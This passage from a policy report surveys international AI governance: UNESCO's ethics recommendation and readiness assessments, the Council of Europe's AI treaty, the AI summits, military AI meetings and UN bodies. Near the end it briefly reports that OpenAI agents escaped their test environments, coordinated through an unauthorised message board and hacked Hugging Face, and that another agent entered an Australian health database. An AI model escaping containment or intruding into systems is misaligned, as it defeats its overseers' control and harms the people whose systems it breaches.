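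Governments set themselves more work on impact assessments. Under paragraphs 50 to 53, they should adopt a procedure, particularly for public authorities, to assess how an AI system would affect rights, jobs and the environment. Outsiders should review the system, and the assessment should be public where appropriate. Developers should test systems that may threaten human rights before selling them, in real-world conditions if needed. A ministry following this procedure before buying software to detect welfare fraud, like the Dutch SyRI system, would have to ask which neighbourhoods the software would single out.

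Russia argued that evaluating countries was outside UNESCO's role and that its assessment tools should be available only on request. Delegates had already agreed that UNESCO would help only "interested Member States", so it cannot assess a country without that country's consent.

Delegates also agreed in paragraph 68 that AI systems should not have legal personality, so that a person or company always remains answerable for them. Japan accepted this but warned against permanently settling a question that might matter later.

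### What other texts took up

Other bodies have reused the general principles more readily than the specific limits. The UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the United States sponsored in 2024, asked states to refrain from using systems that cannot comply with human rights law, but did not single out social scoring or mass surveillance. Latin American and Caribbean governments aligned themselves with UNESCO's principles in the Santiago Declaration of 2023, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026). UNESCO helped organise the meeting that produced it, so the declaration is weaker evidence of spillover than a text from an unconnected body would be.

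The principles draw on earlier work by several organizations. The rapporteur's annex lists the OECD's and the G20's texts, the EU's ethics guidelines and the outcomes of the ITU's AI for Good summits among the documents behind the recommendation. The preamble cites the Human Rights Council's 2019 resolution on digital technologies. So when a national strategy endorses fairness and transparency, it is unclear whether the idea came from UNESCO.

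UNESCO's emphasis on gender is easier to trace. *The Gender Code* (2025) found that UNESCO's text contains detailed measures on gender, such as support for women's businesses and for women in AI research, while the OECD and G20 texts leave much more to interpretation. Researchers have also begun to measure countries on subjects that UNESCO stressed. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) matches its indicators to the recommendation's principles and policy areas, including gender equality and linguistic diversity.

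### The readiness assessments

UNESCO's main tool for putting the recommendation into practice is the readiness assessment methodology, which, according to UNESCO, was launched in Prague on 13 December 2022 together with a method for ethical impact assessments. A government that volunteers answers questions about its laws, society and culture, science and education, economy, and infrastructure. It consults officials, companies, academics and civil society, and the result is a public report with recommendations.

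UNESCO (2025) told a UN commission that over 70 countries were implementing the assessment, but did not say how many had finished. The UN Development Programme runs a similar exercise, and its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) counts 26 national assessments completed since 2024 and ten under way. A small ministry may therefore have to answer both agencies' questions about its country's readiness for AI.

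Outside donors pay for much of UNESCO's programme. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, has funded assessments in 15 countries, Japan in 24 and the European Commission in 18. If these groups do not overlap, they account for 57 of the 70 or so countries.

The reports contain specific and sometimes unflattering findings. In Chile, ministries lacked clear coordination on data quality and management. In Kenya, 17 per cent of rural people had internet access, compared with 44 per cent in towns, and the data centres were mainly in Nairobi. Indonesia spent 0.2 per cent of its national income on research and development. Senegal's farming tools, trained on data from French-speaking cities, worked badly in the countryside.

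It is harder to show that a law or strategy changed as a result. Chile is the best candidate. It completed its assessment in 2023, and in May 2024 the government published a revised AI policy and sent Congress a bill. But the bill sorts AI systems by level of risk, as the EU does, so UNESCO may have influenced the timing more than the content.

In other countries the assessment came after the rules:

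- Kazakhstan's president signed an AI law in November 2025. The country began its assessment the following May, as AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026) reported.
- India published guidelines on AI governance in November 2025 and launched its assessment, for which UNESCO and its partners consulted more than 600 people, at a summit three months later (Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026)).
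- El Salvador's report, presented in 2026, gave the country credit for a legal framework that already existed, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*.

Cambodia will be a better test. OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) summarises the country's assessment, which found no finalised national strategy and some fragmentation among its institutions. The United Nations University (UNU) has meanwhile contributed to a Cambodian strategy for 2025 to 2030. With several UN bodies advising the government, it will be difficult to tell whose advice it took, unless the strategy adopts something that only the assessment proposed.

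### What states and companies report

Reporting is the only real obligation, and many members neglect it. The best figures are for a recommendation on open science that governments adopted at the same 2021 session. UNESCO's *A step towards global open science monitoring* (2025) counted 77 national reports by June 2025, from about 40 per cent of members. UNESCO does not seem to have published a comparable count for the AI recommendation. The method is also limited, because governments described their own progress in the open science reports.

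*Review of management and administration* (Goitsemang, 2026), an outside review for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, found that UNESCO had no central system for tracking decisions and that this weakened accountability. This is another reason to treat UNESCO's claims about follow-up with care, though the finding concerns the agency as a whole, not its work on AI in particular.

Information on companies is more detailed. UNESCO and Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in practice* covers 3,000 companies, of which 44 per cent reported an AI strategy and one in ten had publicly committed to a governance framework. Those commitments could be to any framework, so the share that follows UNESCO's must be smaller. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* adds that 12 per cent offered structured, comprehensive training on AI. The results are more believable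 because UNESCO had no obvious interest in publishing such poor ones four years after the recommendation was adopted.

### A cheap signature or a starting point

Critics of broad ethics texts argue that governments sign them to look responsible and then carry on as before. UNESCO's recommendation is open to this criticism because a government can act on the agreeable ones among its eleven policy areas, such as digital skills, and do nothing about surveillance.

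The assessments can serve the same purpose. GDN Online, a Bahraini news site, reported that the country had achieved "a 100 per cent score" in technology adoption and infrastructure. However, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) describes UNESCO's method as a way to diagnose one country, not a fixed scale for comparing the content of rules. A perfect infrastructure score also doesn't measure what the government does with that infrastructure.

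Supporters reply that many ministries have nobody who could write an AI policy from scratch. The assessment gives such a ministry a list of questions and a reason to involve other departments. Laos began its assessment in January 2025, and a speaker at the launch of the finished report called it "our strategic compass" for solutions suited to the country, according to AI Spectrum India's *Lao PDR sets course for national AI strategy*. UNESCO can also send advisers through the AI Ethics Experts without Borders network, according to ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024*. This is closer to policy advice than the ITU's courses and school clubs.

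Besides its own principles, UNESCO's 2026 guide for lawmakers refers them to transparency rules in France, South Korea and the EU (Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Releases New Guide to Help Lawmakers Worldwide, Navigate AI Regulation*). UNESCO may end up having more effect by sharing other governments' laws than through its own text.

The critics are probably right about governments that already had the staff to regulate AI and had made up their minds. The starting point could matter a good deal in Laos or Cambodia, but an assessment published in 2025 or 2026 has had little time to lead to a law. Neither argument is evidence of displacement. The recommendation did not stop the UN from creating a separate dialogue on AI governance, and UNESCO's members met in March 2026 for an *Informal Consultation with UNESCO Member States on the AI Governance Dialogue* (2026).

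### The American withdrawal

The United States never voted on the recommendation. It had left UNESCO in 2018 and attended the 2021 negotiations as an observer. It rejoined in July 2023, gave notice in July 2025 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026, according to *ユネスコ（UNESCO）の動向と我が国の協力について* (2025), a briefing by Japan's education ministry (MEXT).

AI had more to do with the US return to UNESCO than with its second departure. Officials under President Biden argued in 2023 that the US's absence let China shape international standards on technology and education. In 2025 the Trump administration objected to UNESCO's social and cultural causes and its admission of Palestine. Lee (2026) reported in *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* that the administration accuses the international bodies it is leaving of exceeding their mandates, being inefficient or not adapting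 to American policy. In its paper on the ITU's AI work, published a month later, the US also sought to narrow a UN agency's role.

The US departure changes little for the governments that use the text. They adopted it without the United States, and the main donors to the assessments are not leaving. Audrey Azoulay, UNESCO's director-general until November 2025, put the American share of the total budget at 8 per cent. The loss still comes at a bad time. Digital Watch's *UNESCO Executive Board* describes an agency already under significant financial pressure in late 2025.

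The withdrawal matters more for the companies that build the strongest models, most of which are American. The recommendation reaches companies mainly through their governments. Under paragraph 120, developers from countries that have adopted ethical standards on AI should follow those standards when they export to countries that have none. A ministry in Nairobi or Vientiane can cite that clause to a Japanese supplier, whose government adopted UNESCO's text. It has a weaker case against an American supplier, though even member states cannot be forced to make their companies comply.

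The United States also gives up its vote on UNESCO's future texts. In November 2025, at their conference in Samarkand, the members adopted a similar recommendation on neurotechnology (Smedley, 2025). Non-members can still comment on drafts, as two observers did on the AI text, but the members will decide what to keep.

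## The Council of Europe's AI treaty

While UNESCO's members were agreeing on a voluntary text, the Council of Europe was preparing a legally binding treaty, the first international one on AI. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. By early December 2026, twenty states and the European Union had signed it, but only the EU had ratified it, so it was not yet in force.

The Council of Europe, founded in 1949, is separate from the EU and has more members. Its 46 member states include Britain, Norway, Türkiye and Ukraine, and it works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets individuals take governments to a court in Strasbourg. A state must ratify that convention before it can join the Council, according to CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023).

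The Council is a partial fit for AI. Its founding statute excludes national defence, it doesn't run a market as the EU does, and neither the United States nor China is a member. But its staff and delegates have experience writing treaties, as the Council has drafted more than 200.

### A mandate to write a treaty

The idea for the treaty came from the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, which consists of members of national parliaments. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021) records seven Assembly reports on AI, one of which recommended a binding instrument in 2020. The Assembly says it wanted the instrument to be open to countries outside the Council.

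Governments set up a committee in 2019 to study whether a treaty was feasible. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, began drafting in 2022 with instructions to produce a binding instrument of general principles that was also "conducive to innovation". The CCW's experts, by contrast, had to write "elements" without knowing what kind of document the elements would go into. The Council had also expelled Russia in March 2022, shortly before the drafting committee first met. Foreign ministers adopted the finished text on 17 May 2024.

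### What governments promise

The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) has 36 articles. Most of them commit governments to a result and let them choose the means. The treaty sets out the familiar principles of dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. The articles on remedies and risk give more practical detail.

Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide which families get housing support. The government would have to make sure that:

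- somebody assesses the system's risks to human rights and keeps doing so throughout its life, with testing before first use where appropriate;
- the city documents how it uses the system;
- a rejected family can get enough information to contest the decision, and an authority will hear its complaint;
- an independent body with adequate powers and resources oversees all this.

People who deal with a chatbot should also be told, where appropriate, that it is not a person.

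The treaty does not ban any use of AI. It only requires governments to "assess the need" for a moratorium or ban on uses they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Council of Europe describes this in its brochure as the possibility of "red lines", but each government would set its own.

The treaty's enforcement is light. Governments report within two years of joining and periodically after that, and a conference of the parties can make recommendations. Governments settle disputes by negotiation, and any of them can leave with about three months' notice. The treaty gives individuals no international complaints procedure, although people in the Council's member states can still go to the Strasbourg court if an AI system violates a right protected by the European Convention on Human Rights.

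### Defence, national security and private companies

| Activity | What the treaty requires |
|---|---|
| National defence | Nothing |
| National security | Nothing, but governments must keep to their other obligations under international law |
| Research on systems not yet available for use | Nothing, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| AI used by public bodies, or by companies acting for them | All the main duties |
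| AI used by other companies | Governments must address the risks, but choose how |

The treaty excludes defence because the Council's mandate does. According to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the drafters took the wording from the 1949 statute, so no delegation had to persuade the others to keep autonomous weapons out.

The Council's mandate does not explain the treaty's exemption for national security, since the Strasbourg court has judged surveillance by intelligence agencies for decades. Governments wanted the exemption for their own reasons. For the EU, it matched existing law. According to a proposal reproduced by EU Monitor, the EU's AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for national security, which remains the responsibility of each member state.

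The treaty's national security exemption is limited. According to the Council of Europe, the treaty still covers ordinary police work that does not involve national security, and civilian uses of systems that also serve a security purpose. The treaty applies when police use facial recognition to find a shoplifter, but a government need not apply it when an intelligence service uses the same software to follow a suspected spy. The weak point is that the government makes the first judgement about whether the exemption applies.

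The choice over private companies reflects both the Council's mandate and bargaining. The Council's treaties bind states, and its drafters did not set out to regulate the economic side of AI. The legal scholar Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that negotiating the treaty inside the Council affected how it covers both public authorities and private actors. Yet governments are already expected under human rights law to protect people from abuse by companies, and the committee's early 2023 draft treated public and private actors alike. The Council could have kept that version without exceeding its mandate.

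Under the final text, each government declares either that it will apply the treaty's main chapters to companies or that it will take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option when it signed, and the EU did so when it ratified. Ukraine chose the second. The other signatories can wait to choose until they ratify.

### Governments from outside Europe

Eleven non-European participants joined the talks as observers: the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, Australia, Uruguay, Peru, Mexico, Costa Rica, Argentina and the Holy See, which the Council includes in this group. The EU and 68 representatives of civil society and industry also took part.

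The observer states had no seat on the Committee of Ministers, which adopted the text, so they lacked the veto they would have had in the CCW. Their influence came from the possibility that they would not sign. The drafters hoped the treaty would apply worldwide, so American participation mattered a good deal.

The private sector provision is the change most closely associated with them. Press reports during the negotiations said the United States, supported by Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan, wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies unless a government opted to include companies. The European Commission wanted companies included. The final text is a compromise that requires governments to address companies but not to apply the treaty's detailed duties to them. European Commission (2025) described the result as a binding duty with a choice of method.

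The presence of non-European states also affected the treaty's legal basis. Because they are not parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, each government promises to make AI consistent with the human rights obligations it already has. Norway would be held to the Strasbourg court's case law, and the United States to its constitution and the fairly small number of human rights treaties it has ratified. Another clause lets federal states limit what they promise on behalf of their constituent states or provinces, which suits the United States and Canada but would also help Switzerland.

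Some changes are harder to attribute to particular delegations. The Council of Europe circulated a draft of 18 December 2023 with rival options in brackets, and one version of the preamble called for explainability, human agency and technical robustness. None of those terms survived, and the draft does not show which delegations objected to them.

The United States also affected who could follow the drafting. According to press reports in January 2023, the committee moved the work, at American request, into a group open only to potential parties. NGOs kept their seats in the full committee but could no longer follow the line-by-line drafting. This was a loss for a body that prides itself on openness. Similarly, campaigners had to leave on the last night of the CCW's talks in September 2026.

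Countries that took no part in drafting the treaty can join only after it enters into force, by invitation and with the unanimous consent of the existing parties. No African state took part, so none could sign when Canada and Japan did in February 2025, during the Paris AI summit. The Council of Europe reported that the signing ceremony came just before its event on African engagement in AI governance.

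### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The Dutch government keeps a public record of the treaty's status. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories:

| Group | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Council members (15) | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
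| Other states (5) | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay |
| European Union | Ratified on 15 May 2026 |

Albania was the latest country to sign the treaty, in June 2026. Uruguay is the only Latin American signatory. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* found none from the region in July 2025, although five Latin American countries helped to draft the treaty.

The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. Once it has them, it takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. None of the EU's 27 countries signed separately, so the EU's ratification counts only once, and not towards the three from Council members. The treaty therefore depends on countries such as Albania, Norway, Switzerland and Britain. Even if four of them ratified in December 2026, it would not enter into force until 1 April 2027.

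This delay is not unusual for the Council. Its 1981 data protection convention also needed five ratifications and took more than four and a half years to enter into force. That treaty now has 55 parties, eight of them outside Europe. The Council's 2001 convention on cybercrime took under three years, and the United States, which had helped to draft it, ratified it in 2006. The United States is much less likely to ratify the AI treaty under President Trump, who rejects international control of the technology.

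### Has any national law changed?

The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that members approved the treaty in March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. Ratification changed very little in EU law, because the EU will carry out the treaty mainly through the AI Act, which the Commission proposed a year before the Council of Europe's committee began drafting. The treaty may matter more once it is in force, because the EU could not then repeal the Act's main protections without replacing them, breaking an international commitment or leaving the treaty.

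Switzerland offers better evidence that the treaty has had an effect. It has no general law on AI, and its government decided in February 2025 to ratify the treaty and change Swiss law where necessary. According to Swiss OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), officials are drafting a bill with rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. They plan to consult the public in spring 2027, and parliament has not yet seen the bill. The government might have regulated AI anyway, since Swiss companies that sell to the EU have to follow the AI Act. But the treaty determined which subjects the bill covers, and the government chose it as the basis for a law lighter than the EU's.

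Britain has signed the treaty but has not set a date for ratifying it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who advises a law firm on AI regulation, asked for a date in February 2026 (Hansard, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026) and again in June. The second time, the minister, Baroness Lloyd, gave no date but replied that the treaty was flexible, created no new human rights obligations and left governments broad discretion, including to rely on sector-by-sector regulation (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

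No national law is known to have changed because of the treaty. In the clearest case of borrowed terms, the treaty's drafters took their definition of an AI system from the OECD's revised text of November 2023, explaining that they wanted the same words to apply in different legal systems. They also listed UNESCO's recommendation among the texts they took into account, though this proves little about its influence.

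The drafting did create some lasting expertise. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London, who had prepared the 2021 introduction to the subject with the Council's staff, later developed a method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights and democracy. The committee adopted it in November 2024 as voluntary guidance, so governments can use it without waiting for the treaty.

### Did the drafters give away too much?

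SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* called the treaty laudable in intent but weakened by the exemptions that many nations needed before they would sign. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticised a "blanket exemption" for national security. It also raised the concern that the rules on companies were unclear, since the private sector develops and runs so much of the technology. "Blanket" is too strong, because the exemption leaves other international law in place, but the criticism about companies is harder to answer.

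The drafters reply in the explanatory report that legal systems differ and that every party must address risks from private actors, whatever method it chooses. They expected governments that chose other measures to change their approach as their regulation of companies developed. They also wrote the principles in general terms so that the treaty would still apply to later technology, and the parties can add further instruments to it.

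The same report concedes that voluntary measures may be enough for the private sector. A government could therefore encourage companies to adopt a code of conduct and argue that it had met its obligation. Such a code can have some value, and Switzerland already offers companies template text for one, but it also plans a law. Without that law, a person harmed by a company's system would have little to enforce.

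The concessions were meant to attract governments outside Europe. A stricter treaty with only European members would have largely repeated the AI Act, and the governments most likely to join would have been those that needed it least. Like the landmine ban, it would have left out the United States. So far, however, the concessions have not bound any of the governments they were meant to attract. Five non-European states have signed, but none has ratified, and a signature commits a government to little more than not undermining the treaty while it decides whether to ratify.

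The Council could have negotiated the strict version and let outsiders join later, as some did with the data protection convention. That would have kept the text strict, but the Council would probably have lost the American and Japanese signatures, and nobody knows how many governments would have joined afterwards. Governments' declarations on private companies will provide some evidence of whether the compromise was worthwhile. If Britain, Canada and Japan ratify the treaty and apply its main chapters to companies, the drafters' expectation that governments would grow stricter will look reasonable. If all three choose "other appropriate measures" and list policies they already had, the critics will have been right about that part of the treaty.

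## Forums created for AI, as a comparison

The Council of Europe had to fit its AI treaty around a statute from 1949. Since 2023 governments have also created forums whose only subject is AI. These include a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in England, a separate series on military AI, and a scientific panel and a governance dialogue at the UN. If poor fit were the main obstacle, these forums should do clearly better than the older ones. They have agreed on texts much faster, and the summits seem to have changed what some AI companies do. But they have done no better at getting the United States and China to accept limits on the AI they build.

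### Seven texts in three years

Neither series of summits has a treaty, a secretariat or a decision rule. The host government circulates a draft, officials bargain over it, and each country decides whether to endorse the result. A government that dislikes the text can decline, but unlike in the CCW, it can't stop the others from adopting it.

| Date | Meeting | Who endorsed the text | Who did not |
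|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Military AI, The Hague | About 60 countries, including the United States and China | Russia, which the hosts had not invited |
| November 2023 | AI summit, Bletchley Park | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | None of those invited |
| May 2024 | AI summit, Seoul | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| September 2024 | Military AI, Seoul | About 60 countries | China |
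| February 2025 | AI summit, Paris | About 60 countries, including China and India | United States, Britain |
| February 2026 | Military AI, A Coruña | 35 of the 85 countries present | United States, China |
| February 2026 | AI summit, New Delhi | More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China | No leading AI power |

The AI summits gained signatures partly by changing their focus. The Bletchley Park signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", while those in New Delhi mainly endorsed wider access to AI and voluntary cooperation. Hosts also renamed the event, from the AI Safety Summit to the AI Action Summit in Paris and then the AI Impact Summit in India. A founding mandate would have made these changes harder. The CCW's mandate kept policing out of its talks, but it also kept delegates on the subject of autonomous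 weapons for twelve years.

Britain said it refused to sign in Paris because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. The American acceptance in New Delhi is less informative. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the delegation, told the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, so he evidently thought the declaration involved none.

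### What the companies promised

The most specific commitments came from companies. At the Seoul summit, sixteen of them, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit nine months later. Each framework was to state the level at which severe risks would become intolerable and how the company would stay below it. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Four more companies joined later.

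METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. Mistral, IBM and Zhipu were among the companies without one. Elon Musk's xAI had published only a draft, and later missed its own date for the final version. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise by releasing a new model in March and publishing the safety information weeks later. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

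Three in five is a respectable rate for a voluntary promise, but two companies had published such frameworks before the summit, Anthropic in September 2023 and OpenAI in December. The Seoul summit turned their practice into one that other companies had to explain not following. Lawmakers went further in 2025. The EU's code of practice for makers of general-purpose models calls for similar frameworks, and a Californian law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish them.

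The summits also produced a shared account of the evidence. Governments at Bletchley Park commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, which became the International AI Safety Report. SB 53's rules on reporting incidents draw on it, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, describes a closed discussion that the American think tank Brookings helped to organise. Participants also said that the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law. If they are right, a text from a purpose-built forum has influenced the law in both leading AI powers, which few texts from the older forums have done. The remark about China is anonymous, though, and Chinese regulators may have arrived at such broad categories independently.

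There is also some evidence about conduct. Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test advanced models around the time of the Bletchley summit. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the American institute in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. The next month President Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, but expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Testing survived the change to an administration that rejects most of what the summits said about governance, probably because it also helps American security agencies.

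### Military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started the meetings on responsible military AI, which cover everything from logistics to targeting. The meetings have since lost the support of the United States and China. Both countries endorsed a general call to action in The Hague, but China did not endorse the Seoul text in 2024, and neither endorsed the one in A Coruña. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the difficulty there as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear accepting them before their rivals do.

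In The Hague, the United States also launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The endorsing states agree, among other things, to train personnel, review the legality of military AI and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The Pentagon had adopted many of these measures before the United States asked other states to, so American compliance is weak evidence of the declaration's influence. It would be better evidence if another state changed its army's rules after endorsing. The American rules are now under revision. In June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomy in weapons within 90 days, and to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

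The first version of the American declaration, in February 2023, included a commitment to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States dropped it from the revised version that November. The commitment returned in the text of the 2024 Seoul meeting, which China refused to endorse, but two months later Biden and Xi affirmed much the same commitment. China evidently objected either to the rest of the Seoul text or to joining the other countries that endorsed it, rather than to the commitment itself.

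The Dutch and South Korean governments also took military AI to the General Assembly, which adopted their resolution in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The resolution only asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, but it has since led to regular discussions that include the countries the summit hosts did not invite.

### The UN panel and dialogue

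Governments promised two new UN bodies on AI in the 2024 Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly set them up without a vote in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity and report on the evidence each year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of all member states, which companies, researchers and NGOs also attend.

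The agreement did not last. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States voted against, calling the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. Only Paraguay joined it, and the vote was 117 to 2. The United States had made nearly the same complaint about older agencies, so governments did not avoid it by designing a body for AI.

The panel, co-chaired by Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report to the dialogue in Geneva on 6 July. It estimated that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. The report also addresses a problem for any evidence-based body working on AI, which is that it may be too late to act by the time evidence of a danger is clear. The panel's mandate allows it to inform policy but not prescribe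 it, and the co-chairs declined to make recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

Attendance was good, although the counts differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries. Either country count is several times the number at Bletchley Park.

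Delegates did not adopt a text. The two ambassadors who chaired the meeting, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary listing four areas of "emerging convergence". As reproduced in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the first is that AI holds promise for development if countries build capacity and weigh the risks, and another is that gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit. Hardly anyone would dispute either. No government had to approve the summary, so it does not reach even the weakest level of evidence for a norm.

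The consultations beforehand, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, were more revealing. Governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Many governments in Geneva wanted roughly what they already ask of the ITU. Designing a forum for AI therefore does not settle which problem it should address.

Some participants in the Brookings discussion called the dialogue the first real chance for poorer countries to shape the direction of AI governance, and others found it abstract. Participants in Geneva workshops held by the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies and NGOs concerned with free expression and privacy, were harsher. They said that multilateral talks on AI had created places to exchange views but had not shown how those views affect outcomes.

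The dialogue may have little time to improve. It has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the panel's mandate runs for three years. The panel could therefore continue after the dialogue it reports to has ended.

So far the panel looks the more useful of the two. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel had published a brief on the episode by the opening of the General Assembly in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The CCW has no standing group of scientists who could do the same after an incident with a weapon.

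### The Security Council

None of these forums can oblige a state to do anything, but the UN Security Council can. Its decisions bind every UN member if nine of its fifteen members agree and none of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) vetoes them. In 2004 it ordered all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists.

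The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and its second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea convened another in September 2025. On 23 September 2026 France, which held the presidency, called ministers to a briefing on the most advanced models. It was the first Council meeting to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

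Bengio, one of the invited speakers, told the Council that "the dangers are real and imminent" (*AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, Reuters, carried by BNN Bloomberg, 2026). He called for a licensing system for the most advanced AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). He and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both wanted an international system for reporting AI incidents. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) has the fullest list of the speakers' requests.

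Amodei's proposal suits the Council unusually well, because the Council's 2004 decision already covers biological weapons and could be a model for a new decision. But the governments did not take it up. The Center on International Cooperation reported that Kratsios did not want talks between countries to "drift toward global governance". The French foreign minister wanted common rules within the UN. Russia's representative said that each state should decide for itself how humans control AI, according to the Chinese-language report by 尚 and 谭 (2026), *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Russia had taken the same position on autonomous weapons in the CCW that month.

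On 24 November, three days after the CCW's review conference ended, the Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. Guterres asked for common baselines for the most advanced AI and common methods of checking its risks. He also repeated his call for urgent negotiations on autonomous weapons (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). India called for human oversight of AI in armed conflict (Deccan Chronicle, *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts*, 2026). India had objected when the Human Rights Council took up military technology, arguing that the CCW was already dealing with it.

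Press and UN accounts of the two meetings record no decision. The closest thing to a result is an informal expert group on technology, peace and security, which first met on 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Global Issues also reported at the time that the Council was due to adopt a statement on terrorism in September, after reportedly tense talks over its wording on new technology. Such a statement needs the agreement of all fifteen members and creates no new legal obligation.

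The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* attributes this to procedures from the age of telegrams. That can't be the whole explanation, since the Council passed a sweeping binding resolution on terrorism seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report from the Center on International Cooperation, describes a deeper mismatch. The Council deals with identifiable culprits, but AI makes it hard to tell who carried out an attack, and the Council has no regular access to technical advice. The report also concludes that the permanent members do not agree enough to create a dedicated body, so it recommends making better use of existing ones. The new expert group is a modest step of that kind. It might help with the lack of expertise, but disagreement among the permanent members is the greater obstacle.

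The United States and China did make a narrow bilateral deal on AI incidents that September, outside the Council and every other forum described here.

### What the new forums took from the old ones

The text of the 2024 Seoul meeting on military AI contains the clearest borrowing from the CCW. Its endorsers agreed that responsibility and accountability "can never be transferred to machines". The CCW's parties had adopted almost the same words as a guiding principle five years earlier. The Seoul text applies the idea to all military uses of AI, so this is real spillover, though many of the same governments agreed to both texts.

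"Meaningful human control" is now used further from its original context. Xinhua reported that Altman told the Security Council that advanced AI must stay under meaningful human control. If he used those words, an NGO's phrase for individual attacks is now applied to the behaviour of software in general, which shows that the phrase is familiar but now specifies little.

The summits drew on the civilian bodies mostly by citing them. Signatories of the Paris statement listed UNESCO's recommendation and the Council of Europe's work among existing initiatives, without adopting any particular provision. The ITU held its own "AI Governance Dialogue" in July 2025, described in Al Mesmar and Bouverot's *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (2025). In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the ITU then proposed the "Ten Pillars" from that meeting as an input to the UN dialogue.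 Nothing in the published parts of the UN summary depends on the pillars.

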